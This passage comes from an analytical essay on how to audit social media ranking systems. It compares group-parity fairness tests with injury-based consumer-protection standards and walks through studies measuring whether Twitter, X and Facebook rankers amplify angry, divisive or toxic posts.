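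Engineers can try to remove the trait from the embedding as a whole. *Simultaneous Unlearning* trains a second model to predict each user's gender and age from the embedding, and trains the recommender to make those predictions less accurate while still predicting what the user will choose. The method removed these traits at least as well as earlier methods, and its recommendations remained competitive in accuracy. This is encouraging for privacy, but a stronger model might still recover the traits from the embedding.

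Removing all information about sex from an embedding would also make the feed worse for users, because the clicks that indicate a user's interests can also indicate their sex. A feed that relied on such an embedding would have to show each kind of post to men and women at the same rate. Suppose 20 of 100 women and 2 of 100 men want videos about pregnancy. At any common rate, the feed would get at least 18 of the 200 users wrong, either by showing the videos to people who didn't want them or by withholding them from people who did.

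Lenders face a similar conflict over income, which correlates with race and also predicts repayment. Courts have settled that conflict by accepting creditworthiness as a legitimate need. In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) asks the underlying question of when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. An auditor of a feed can often avoid that question by looking at what a signal leads the feed to show. If watching diet videos leads to recipes for most users but posts that promote starvation for some, the auditor can object to the starvation posts without deciding whether an interest in diets is a proxy for being a girl.

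### Politics that the feed helped to produce

On a feed, the groups that auditors compare may depend on the ranking being audited. In lending, a bank's decision can change some of the things that auditors control for, since a person who never gets a loan never builds a credit history, but it can't change an applicant's race, so the groups stay the same.

Suppose 1,000 users have no political preference and click on a tenth of the political posts they see, whichever side the posts come from. The platform randomly selects half of them and shows each user 80 right-wing posts and 20 left-wing ones. It shows the other half the reverse. Each user in the first half clicks on 8 right-wing posts and 2 left-wing ones. An auditor who infers politics from clicks will label these users right-leaning, and will then find that right-leaning users see four times as many right-wing posts as left-wing ones.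 The platform's random selection produced the clicks that the auditor took for a preference, so the platform wrongly appears to be giving people what they want.

Controlling for ideology makes things worse because it removes the effect the auditor is looking for. Within each of the two groups, every user gets the same mix of posts, so an auditor who compares users with the same inferred politics will find no difference.

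The solution is to establish people's politics before measuring their feeds. Morosini and colleagues did this with their personas, and an auditor studying real people can use a survey or party registration. A survey can't undo the influence of past feeds, but it ensures that the feed being audited didn't create the groups during the study, which is enough to answer questions about the current ranking.

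### Nothing corresponds to repayment

Many fairness tests compare a model's errors across groups, where an error is a gap between the prediction and the truth. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, list several measures that an auditor might equalise. In their cancer screening example, recall is the share of people who will develop cancer whom the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who really have cancer. Calculating either measure requires eventually finding out who has the disease.

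On a feed, recall would be the share of the posts a user would value that the feed shows. Nobody has a list of those posts. The available record is engagement, which the platform uses to train its predictors and which critics suspect of causing the harm. Suppose a predictor gives viewers a 5% chance of replying to a friend's question and a 5% chance of replying to a jibe at a rival party, and 5 in 100 viewers reply to each. The predictor is perfectly accurate, and it could be equally accurate for men and women and for Black and White users. It would then pass every test that compares errors between groups, even though a reply is only a loose proxy for interest.

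Lenders have gaps in their data too, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. But a lender could fill this gap by approving a few borderline applicants at random and seeing whether they repay. A platform that showed users random posts would learn how many more people reply to them, but not whether the replies were a good thing.

Asking users is a partial substitute. But in the Twitter experiment that compared ranked and chronological feeds, the result depended on whether the auditor counted all tweets or only political ones. A reader's rating is also weak evidence of harm to anyone else.

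### Equal shares of a harmful feed

Disparate impact is a comparative idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes between comparative complaints, which concern how a person fares relative to others, and non-comparative ones, which would stand even if everybody fared the same. Complaints about angry or divisive feeds are mostly non-comparative. The table shows how three feeds would do under a parity test based on the four-fifths rule and under a fixed limit of 8 harmful posts per 100.

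| Feed | Harmful posts per 100, men | Harmful posts per 100, women | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Parity test | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | Fail | Pass |

Feed C would be far better for both sexes than feed A, yet C is the only one that fails the parity test. A platform could make C pass by adding one harmful post per 100 to the men's feeds, which would bring the ratio to 5/6, or 0.83. In *AI and anti-discrimination law* (2022), a commentary on a talk by Wachter, Gornet makes the general point that a system can treat everybody badly and still satisfy a parity measure.

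Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, and argue that it is common in fair machine learning. A cancer-screening model can equalise recall between two groups by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well, which helps neither group. They accept that one group may have to lose something for another to gain, but they object to losses that only close the gap. Meta's ad system may have come close to levelling down in some of the independent tests, where the gap between groups shrank but both groups saw the ad less.

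They propose minimum standards that a system must meet for every group. For a harmful kind of post, the equivalent is a maximum, as in the last column of the table. Someone has to choose that maximum, and the 8 used here is arbitrary. But the four-fifths rule is also a convention, and a limit on harm at least applies to what people object to.

A limit on average exposure would not be enough. An average of 5 harmful posts per 100 could mean that everyone sees about 5. It could also mean that nine-tenths of users see 2 and the other tenth see 32, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5. An auditor can detect the second pattern by ranking users by their exposure and looking at the worst-affected tenth. This needs no information about race, age or mood, so it avoids the problem of missing labels. Learning later that most of the worst-affected users are teenagers would help to explain and fix the harm.

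### Where comparing groups still works

Group tests are still the right tool when a feed distributes something that people should have an equal chance to get. Job and housing ads are the clearest case, because a woman who never sees a job ad has lost an opportunity even if she never finds out. The flaws in Meta's settlement came from its metric, so they aren't evidence against comparing groups.

The visibility of minority authors is another, harder case. An auditor can recruit authors who state their own race, rather than guess it from names, and compare the exposure of their posts, but follower counts are still an unreliable baseline for that comparison. With the platform's cooperation, an auditor could also check whether the predictors underestimate how many replies or likes posts by Black authors will get. Engagement is a poor measure of a post's value, but these predictors are meant to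 forecast it, so a consistent error against one group of authors would be a real fault. The test would miss prejudice among readers, because a predictor that correctly forecasts that readers will ignore Black authors makes no error.

Age is easier to work with than race because platforms ask for a date of birth. The paired accounts on TikTok showed how comparing minors with adults can test a specific legal rule, but the comparison could not establish whether the adults' feeds were acceptable.

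### A standard based on injury

US consumer law has a test that doesn't depend on protected groups. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, and lawyers call this ban and similar ones UDAP, for "unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC set out these conditions in a 1980 policy statement. According to a later FTC account, the agency had alarmed Congress in the 1970s by overusing its unfairness powers to enforce its own idea of public policy. Congress wrote the test into law in 1994.

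Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, compare this test with disparate impact by applying both to simulated lending. They trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three public datasets, covering income, credit risk and mortgage approvals. For each dataset they chose a baseline model and asked which of the others would count as acceptable replacements. Under their reading of disparate impact, an alternative had to stay within a fixed distance of the baseline's accuracy, at most 2 percentage points. Under their reading of unfairness, the lender could give up more accuracy if the disparity fell by enough:

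loss of accuracy ≤ c × reduction in disparity

They tried values of c from 0.25, where each point of accuracy lost must reduce disparity by at least four points, to 1, where it must reduce disparity by at least one. The two tests often disagreed. On the income data, one model lost up to 1 point of accuracy and reduced disparity by only 0.75 points, so it passed the looser versions of the disparate impact test but failed every version of the unfairness test. On the credit-risk data, some models nearly eliminated the disparity but lost 4.5 points of accuracy, which was too much for the disparate impact test, though they could still pass the unfairness test.

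The simulation still measures injury as a gap in approval rates between groups, so a feed that harmed everyone equally would pass. The legal test isn't limited to such gaps, and an auditor could replace "reduction in disparity" with "reduction in harmful posts" and keep the rest. But Gillis and colleagues chose their values of c for illustration, and no regulator has said what c should be, even for loans.

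Substantial injury is the hardest condition to meet for divisive posts. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said that injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough, and the agency would not ban an advertisement for offending some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. An auditor who finds that a feed contains 30% more divisive posts than a baseline would therefore also have to show how the extra posts injure people. Greater hostility between parties is a harm to the public, which doesn't fit easily into a law about consumers.

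The case is stronger for posts that promote self-harm or starvation, because they threaten health. The FTC also accepts that a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, can be substantial. If a ranking rule gave each of 10 million teenagers an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious eating disorder, it would cause about 1,000 cases, although no family could prove that the feed caused their child's disorder.

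Gillis and colleagues report that regulators and scholars have treated discrimination as not reasonably avoidable by definition, because people can't change their race. But users of a feed can block authors, skip posts or leave, and on some platforms they can switch to a chronological feed. The YouTube experiment with automated accounts suggests that changing viewing habits can also remove most unwanted recommendations.

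But the FTC is concerned with practices that prevent people from choosing freely, such as withholding important information or exploiting "highly susceptible" customers, as in its example of selling fake cures to cancer patients. A depressed fifteen-year-old may be in a similar position. Wachter's five sources of artificial immutability work better as reasons why a user can't avoid an injury than as grounds for treating users as a protected group. For example, people can't be expected to stop pausing on posts if they don't know that pausing brings them more posts of the same kind. Auditors can test whether users can avoid the injury by giving two sets of synthetic accounts the same history, having only one set use the platform's controls, and comparing how many harmful posts each set sees afterwards.

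Whether benefits outweigh a harm depends heavily on what the auditor counts as the practice. Gillis and colleagues warn that if the benefit is everything an AI system does for a lender, almost any harm will look justified. They count only the benefits that depend on the specific practice. For a feed, an auditor should therefore compare, for example, the current weight on replies with a lower one, rather than social media with no social media. The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including those on the flow of information. A ranking with fewer divisive posts might also contain less political news, and an auditor would have to measure both.

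Federal regulators have rarely applied the test to algorithms. The FTC first treated discrimination as an unfair practice in a 2022 case against the car dealer Passport. A court struck down a similar move by the CFPB in 2023, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. Gillis and colleagues expect state laws to matter more. Every state bans unfair or deceptive practices in some form, although many exempt certain industries.

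New Mexico has used consumer law against Meta with some success, but mostly over what the company told its users. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram and for exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In September a jury found 43,899,720 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Meta committed these violations by misleading users about matters such as their data, misinformation and hate speech. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). A platform with the same ranking but more honest public statements might have avoided the September verdict.

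In August, the state also won a $567 million order against Meta, this time for creating a nuisance. The judge told Meta to keep under-18s from using Facebook and Instagram for more than 90 hours a month (MediaPost, *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, 2026). A teenager who reaches that limit will see fewer harmful posts in total, but the limit doesn't reduce the share of harmful posts in the feed.

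## Measuring whether ranking favours arousing or divisive posts

An auditor doesn't need to sort users into protected groups to test whether a ranker favours angry or divisive posts. Auditors usually compare a user's ranked feed with a baseline and check which contains more of such posts. The most detailed published example is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which reports an experiment that Smitha Milli and five colleagues ran on Twitter in February 2023.

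### From two feeds to one number

Milli and colleagues recruited US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They collected the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked and chronological feeds, using an overlay to hide the ranked feed during collection. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. People could take part up to four times, and the final data contain 1,730 sets of answers from 806 people.

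Readers judged how angry, anxious, sad or happy each tweet's author was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right. They also said whether it expressed hostility towards the side opposed to the author's (the paper calls this out-group animosity) and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Tweets that weren't political counted as zero on these questions.

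For each question, the effect of ranking is

effect = average over users of (mean answer for ranked tweets − mean answer for chronological tweets)

Each user counts once, however often they took part. The researchers divided the effect by the standard deviation of users' chronological averages so that they could compare questions with different scales.

To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they used a permutation test. If ranking had no effect, it wouldn't matter which of a user's two feeds was labelled "ranked". The test therefore randomly decides whether to swap each user's labels, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give an average difference at least as far from zero as the real one. For example, if the ranked feed were angrier by the same amount for each of ten users, only 2 of the 1,024 possible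 labellings would give an average that far from zero, so the p-value would be about 0.002.

The researchers tested 26 outcomes, all of which they had publicly registered in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false finding in 26 tests. They found 20 significant effects. All 20 remained significant after a correction that limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant findings that are false, to about 1%. That rate implies roughly 0.2 false findings among the 20.

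The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/26 = 0.0019. The main results on anger, partisanship and hostility would also pass this threshold, but the results on which tweets users said they wanted would not.

### What ranking did to Twitter feeds in 2023

| Outcome | Scale | Chronological mean | Ranked mean | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
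| Author's anger | 0 to 4 | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | 0 to 4 | 0.391 | 0.492 | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | 0 to 4 | 0.293 | 0.378 | +0.22 |
| Author's happiness | 0 to 4 | 1.307 | 1.330 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Reader's anger | 0 to 4 | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | 0 to 4 | 0.941 | 1.030 | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | 0 to 2 | 0.151 | 0.202 | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | 0 or 1 | 0.085 | 0.116 | +0.24 |
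| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −2 to 2 | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings towards their own side | −2 to 2 | 0.060 | 0.074 | +0.08 |

The standardised effects can seem larger than they are. The 0.47 for anger is a rise of 0.19 points on a five-step scale, because the standard deviation was only about 0.4. Readers detected at least some anger in 18% of chronological tweets and 26% of ranked ones, an amplification of 41%. Out-group animosity appeared in 8.5% of chronological tweets and 11.6% of ranked ones, an amplification of 36%, or about one extra hostile tweet in every 32.

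Among political tweets alone, the share with some anger rose from 52% to 62%, so the increase didn't come only from showing people more politics. Ranking also made both left-leaning and right-leaning users feel worse about the other side. But readers gave these reactions straight after reading a tweet, and for 59% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, they said their view of the other side hadn't changed.

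Readers felt happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that it would make them happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep whichever ranking brings users back.

The experiment took place a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and his tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds but only 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer reported that month that Twitter had changed its code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. His tweets made up about 8% of the ranked feed, so they could have affected the results, but probably not enough to explain them. If half of his extra tweets had been angry, they would have raised the share of angry tweets by a little over 2 percentage points, out of a total rise of 7.6.

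The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall, and 77% of them leaned left. The averages therefore describe one month of feeds, mostly those of left-leaning Americans.

### What the baseline contains

In the Twitter experiment, the chronological feed strongly favoured frequent posters. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones, and *The New York Times* fell from 529 appearances to 135. Most of the accounts that lost the most visibility under ranking were news outlets.

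Limiting how many posts a feed shows from each account can make a ranker look as if it favours anger. Suppose a user follows a news agency that posts ten calm items a day and ten friends who post once each, two of them angrily. Of the 20 posts, 10% are angry. A ranker that showed one randomly chosen post from each account would produce a feed of 11 posts, of which 18% are angry. An auditor comparing the feed with all 20 posts would report that the ranker amplified angry posts by about 80%, although anger had no effect on which posts it showed.

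Ranked feeds also include posts from strangers, which a chronological feed mostly lacks. Suppose 10% of posts from followed accounts are divisive in both feeds, but strangers supply 40% of the ranked feed and 20% of their posts are divisive. The ranked feed then contains 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14% divisive posts, an amplification of 40%, even though the ranking did not favour divisive posts from followed accounts. Because the platform chose to add the strangers' posts, the 40% is a fair measure of the effect of switching feeds, but a poor measure of how the ranker orders a given set of posts.

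Bouchaud and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 audit by excluding tweets from accounts their volunteers didn't follow. The volunteers, most of them in France, installed an extension that recorded the tweets on their screens. The researchers compared the recorded tweets with those the followed accounts had published over the same weeks.

About 2.2% of the published tweets were toxic, meaning they contained things like insults, threats or obscenities. Toxic tweets made up about 3.3% of the displayed tweets, a share 48.7% higher. The same method gave an amplification of 32% for an earlier one-month period. Strangers' tweets made up about 37% of the volunteers' feeds, but the calculation excludes them, so they can't explain either result.

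The pool of published tweets contains more tweets from frequent posters, just as a chronological feed does. Tweets from the least active tenth of followed accounts gained 162% in visibility, while those from accounts that posted more than ten times a day lost 22%. If tweets from less active accounts tend to be more toxic, some of the amplification of toxic tweets comes from Twitter ranking those accounts higher.

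An auditor could remove both problems by checking whether the ranked feed picks each account's angrier posts. This check would be too narrow by itself, because a ranker can also favour anger by promoting angry authors.

Past ranking affects the chronological baseline too, through whom people follow and possibly through what they write. Authors may have learned to write angrier posts because the ranker shows such posts to more people. The chronological feed would then contain more anger than it would have without past ranking, and comparing the two feeds would understate the ranker's full effect.

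Auditors can also use a second ranked feed as a baseline. An experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological control and with a feed that gave less weight to very frequent posters and toxic posts. Comparison with the chronological control helps show whether ranking by engagement adds toxic posts, and comparison with the redesigned feed helps show whether a platform could avoid them while still ranking posts.

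### Anger, toxicity and divisiveness

Researchers sometimes treat arousal, divisiveness and toxicity as the same thing, but a post can have one without the others. An angry complaint about a cancelled train needn't attack any group. A calm claim that immigrants can't be trusted is divisive, but software that looks for insults and obscenities may miss it.

The choice of label can greatly change the result. In the audit by Bouchaud and colleagues, ranking amplified toxic tweets by 48.7% but tweets with a negative tone by only 5.8%. The smaller percentage could still mean more extra tweets. If 30% of published tweets were negative, a 5.8% gain would add 1.7 negative tweets per 100, compared with 1.1 extra toxic ones. The later audit of X with artificial users used different classifiers and a different baseline, so its figures for toxic and divisive posts don't show whether X had become better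 or worse than Twitter.

Counting political posts isn't a good way to measure whether ranking favours divisive ones either. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed, by account, the data from the 2023 Twitter experiment. It used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify whether each tweet was political and whether it stirred up conflict. Accounts that posted more conflict-stirring tweets reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, after adjusting for other features of the account, but accounts that posted more political tweets reached fewer.

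Software makes mistakes with these labels. One of the researchers labelled 200 tweets by hand to check the conflict label, and the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.7. A model would get that score if 70% of the tweets it flagged stirred up conflict and it found 70% of all such tweets.

If a classifier's error rates are the same in both feeds, its errors usually make amplification look smaller. Suppose the true share of divisive posts rises from 10% to 13%, and the classifier catches 80% of divisive posts but also flags 10% of the others. The measured shares are 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 17% and 0.8 × 13 + 0.1 × 87 = 19.1%, so the measured amplification is 12%, while the true amplification is 30%.

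A classifier that makes more errors on political posts can make a feed seem to amplify divisive posts when it doesn't. If the classifier labels one in five calm political posts as divisive and makes no other errors, a feed with ten more calm political posts per 100 than another will seem to have two more divisive ones. Auditors should check the classifier separately on political posts from each feed, because a good average score can hide this problem.

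Milli and colleagues dealt with the problem by also asking GPT-4 the questions that readers had answered about each tweet's author. It gave usable answers for 24,998 of 28,301 tweets. The overall results were close, with a rise in anger of 0.55 standard deviations using GPT-4's labels and 0.47 using readers' labels, and a rise in out-group animosity of 0.25 and 0.24 respectively.

GPT-4's ratings and readers' ratings differed more on political tweets, where ranking raised anger by 0.46 points on the five-step scale according to GPT-4 and by 0.30 according to readers. GPT-4 was given only the text, without pictures or linked pages, and readers' own politics may have affected their judgment. Neither weakness is likely to have produced the main results, because the two sets of ratings agree on them, but the size of the effect on political tweets is less certain than its direction.

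### One ranker, several verdicts

Outsiders who audit a real platform can't easily check their findings, because they don't know exactly how its ranker works. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, avoided this problem by building a ranker themselves. They trained models on volunteers' likes and retweets, then used a database of political tweets to simulate 15 days of feeds for 6,363 French accounts. The ranked feed ordered recent tweets from followed accounts by the sum of the predicted probabilities of a like and a retweet. The baseline showed the newest tweets first. The ranker stayed the same throughout, so differences between the results below come from the design of the audit.

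| What the auditor measures | One design | Another design |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | 1.7 times as old, for accounts that follow 10 to 100 others | 5.8 times as old, for accounts that follow as many others as real users do |
| Variety of authors in the ranked feed compared with the chronological one | 40% lower in the first ten tweets | 30% lower over sessions of realistic length |
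| Amplification of far-left politicians from the party LFI among far-left users | −10%, counting users who saw at least one tweet | +34%, counting every appearance of a tweet |

In the last row, counting users and counting appearances give opposite results for the same feeds. This can happen if, for example, 50 users see two of the party's tweets each in the chronological feed, while 45 users see three each in the ranked feed. The number of users falls by 10%, but appearances rise from 100 to 135. A ranker could likewise show divisive posts to fewer people while showing those people more of them. An auditor concerned about heavy exposure should count appearances.

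The middle row matters for the Twitter experiment, which used only the first ten tweets. The typical session in the volunteers' data was 30 tweets long, so the effects on anger might be smaller over a whole session. This evidence is indirect, because the simulation measured the variety of authors, not their anger. Milli and colleagues also found about the same effects whether they used the first five tweets or all ten.

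An audit's conclusion can also depend on whether the auditor analyses all users together. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, an early large audit by Twitter's own researchers, used a control group of nearly two million users without the ranked feed and concluded that Twitter amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The researchers didn't split users by their politics, and they measured the reach of politicians and news sources, so the result provides little evidence about angry posts.

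Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation gave a similar result when they pooled all users. Tweets by far-right members of parliament appeared 70% more often in the ranked feed. But for far-left users alone, tweets by communist members appeared 42% more often and those by President Macron's centrist party 31% less often. The simulated ranker mostly showed people politicians they agreed with. The pooled result leaned right because of how the groups of users added up, not because the ranker favoured the right.

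This doesn't prove the same was true of Twitter, because the simulation left out strangers' posts and used only two kinds of engagement, weighted equally. In the real feeds that Bouchaud and colleagues recorded, far-left volunteers saw 22% more of the far-left accounts they followed, but centre-right volunteers saw 24% less of the like-minded accounts they followed. Only 33 volunteers were centre-right, but a ranker that simply favoured agreement should have shown them more of these accounts too.

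*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* offers another explanation for the apparent tilt to the right. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed, but they also posted more conflict-stirring tweets and got more replies and retweets from Musk. Once the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones, although left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones. Users did see more of the right-leaning accounts, but the adjustment suggests that their behaviour was a large part of the reason. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so it can't show that stirring up conflict caused the gain.

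### Whether the ranker gives users what they want

A defender of engagement ranking can accept all of these measurements and reply that people see angrier posts because they like them. Economists often trust what people choose (revealed preferences) over what they say they want (stated preferences), because survey answers may not predict behaviour. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. A chronological feed also lets users choose which accounts to follow, but not which of each account's posts to see. The ranker could be selecting the posts that users would choose themselves if they had better controls.

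Time spent on a platform is weak evidence that users value what it shows them. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising and depend on users viewing or clicking on as many ads as possible. Extra time therefore benefits the company whether or not users are glad they spent it.

Milli and colleagues tested the argument more directly by asking participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

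| Answer | All tweets, chronological | All tweets, ranked | Political tweets, chronological | Political tweets, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

A chronological feed shows tweets from followed accounts without predicting which ones a user will like. A ranker that predicted this well should do much better, but the share of tweets users wanted was only 2 percentage points higher in Twitter's ranked feed than in the chronological one, and it was lower for political tweets. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ranker merely gave people what they wanted. Still, users wanted more than half of the political tweets it selected.

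Disagreement, rather than anger, may explain the lower ratings. The ranked feed raised the right-leaning share of political tweets shown to left-leaning users from 8% to 16%. Most participants leaned left, and some may have rejected even politely worded tweets because they disagreed with them. The result on political tweets is also one of the results that would fail the stricter correction for multiple tests.

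*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares people's X feeds with what they say they value in life. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label each post for 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They then correlated each user's own ranking of these values with the order in which the values appeared in that user's feed. A correlation of +1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

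The values expressed in posts from followed accounts correlated with users' own values at +0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that X amplified among those posts correlated with users' own values at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

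These correlations are weak, and values are an indirect guide to what someone wants to read. A person who cares about kindness may still want to know about a massacre. The study also found that the posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.41, while replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans). This finding rests on only 961 actions by 149 people. If it holds up, engagement doesn't reveal a single preference that a ranker could follow, and a platform that gives heavy weight to replies will show the same user different posts from one that gives heavy weight to likes.

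A survey can show that engagement and stated wishes differ, but it can't show which reflects the user's real preference. Someone may ask for more foreign news because it sounds respectable and then scroll past it, or read a quarrel to the end and regret it a minute later. The setting also matters, since participants in the Twitter experiment earned $10 for thinking about some twenty tweets one at a time, which is not how people usually read a feed.

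Showing users the posts they say they want doesn't necessarily make a feed less hostile to their political opponents. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets users said they wanted, the share of political tweets that were hostile to those opponents stayed about the same.

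## Finding which part of the ranking objective is responsible

A ranked feed can contain more angry posts than a baseline because of the ranking objective, but also because of the choice of candidates, the filters, the supply of posts or readers' own habits. An auditor has to rule out these other causes before attributing the increase to the objective.

### Other sources of amplification

On each of three imaginary platforms, 10% of recent posts from followed accounts are divisive.

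| Share of divisive posts | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent posts from followed accounts | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Candidates gathered | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Candidates left after filtering | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Top of the ranked feed | 15% | 15% | 15% |

An auditor who compares the first and last rows will report an amplification of 50% for all three platforms. The increase comes from the choice of candidates on platform A and from moderation on platform B. If platform B gathers 150 posts, 15 of them divisive, and a spam filter wrongly removes 50 calm posts and no divisive ones, the divisive share rises from 10% to 15%. The increase arises during ranking only on platform C, and even there the cause could be a faulty predictor or a later adjustment to the scores.

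X has rules at all of these stages. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post analysing the code X released in August 2026, reports that a post skips 26 visibility checks if the viewer follows its author. After scoring, an author's second post in a batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. As in the earlier example of the news agency and the ten friends, such a rule can favour anger even though it is meant to add variety.

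The pattern of amplification can narrow down the possible causes. Morosini and colleagues found a similar tilt to the right for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which makes a cause that works through each user's own tastes less likely. But a large supply of popular right-leaning posts from strangers would also tilt what both groups see, as would a filter that removed more left-leaning posts.

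Readers' behaviour is harder to separate from the objective, because the score multiplies the chance of a reply by the weight the objective gives to replies. Suppose a viewer's chance of replying is 0.6 percentage points higher for a jibe than for a calm post. With a reply weight of 5, the jibe gains 5 × 0.006 = 0.03 in score. It would gain nothing if the weight were zero or if the viewer replied to both kinds of post equally often, so the 0.03 cannot be divided into a part due to the viewer and a part due to the platform. An auditor can still ask the useful question about the objective, which is how the feed would change if the weight were lower and the viewer behaved the same way.

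### Facebook's points for comments and emoji

Facebook's internal records contain a well-known attempt to find which part of a ranking objective was responsible for harm. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen, that the new objective gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. An angry reaction therefore counted as much as five likes, and a long insulting comment could count as much as thirty.

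The Washington Post, drawing on the same disclosures, reported that Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight on angry reactions in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its staff then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were as active as before.

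This is better evidence about an objective than a comparison of two feeds, because the company changed the weights and observed the effect. However, Facebook changed the weights on "love" and "sad" reactions at the same time, so the result reflects the combined changes. The 2019 correlation alone would not have been enough, because posts that make people angry may also spread through comments and shares. In that case, removing the points for the angry reaction would have changed little.

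### Reading X's code and weights

Outsiders got their first look at a major platform's formula when Twitter published its code on 31 March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls the formula the most important part of the release and notes that it wasn't in the code. Twitter adjusted the formula's weights too often to keep them in the code, so it published them in a separate file, which had already changed once by the time he wrote. Twitter withheld the trained models because releasing them would have exposed users' data. It also left out most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts.

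Narayanan also warns against treating a tweet's score as a measure of its reach. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. The audience for those tweets could have grown by more or less than that, depending on which tweets they were competing with and how readers reacted, and only Twitter could have measured the change.

Later releases contained more code but not always more information. The 2025 version that Bekavac and Mayer audited has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision in the finished timeline back to the components that produced it, then sorted the components by how much a reader could learn about them. For some, such as the formula that scores an account's reputation from 0 to 100, the code contains both the logic and the numbers. For others, it contains the logic but not the numbers in use, only a call to an outside service,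 or only a name. Most of the components that filter and rank posts are in the last two groups.

They found 13 places where running code depends on a model, list or setting that X had not released, and 36 references to parameters in old code that the current system never calls. An auditor who didn't check whether code was still in use could have spent weeks investigating settings that have no effect on anyone's feed.

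In January 2026 X published a redesigned system. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company had removed every hand-made feature and relied on a model based on Grok to learn what each user would find relevant from that user's history. A preference for angry posts in such a system may not appear in the code, because it would be spread across the parameters the model learned in training. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that a partial release would settle the accusations of bias against X, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts was unclear.

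The August 2026 release added the settings, filters and weights, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X's vice-president of product told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the systems, including the ranker. The release may have resolved some of the 13 dead ends. But outsiders still can't confirm that the published code is the code that runs, a more basic problem that Bekavac and Mayer raise about any such release.

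Li and Gao's study lists the main weights for 2023, and Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists those for 2026.

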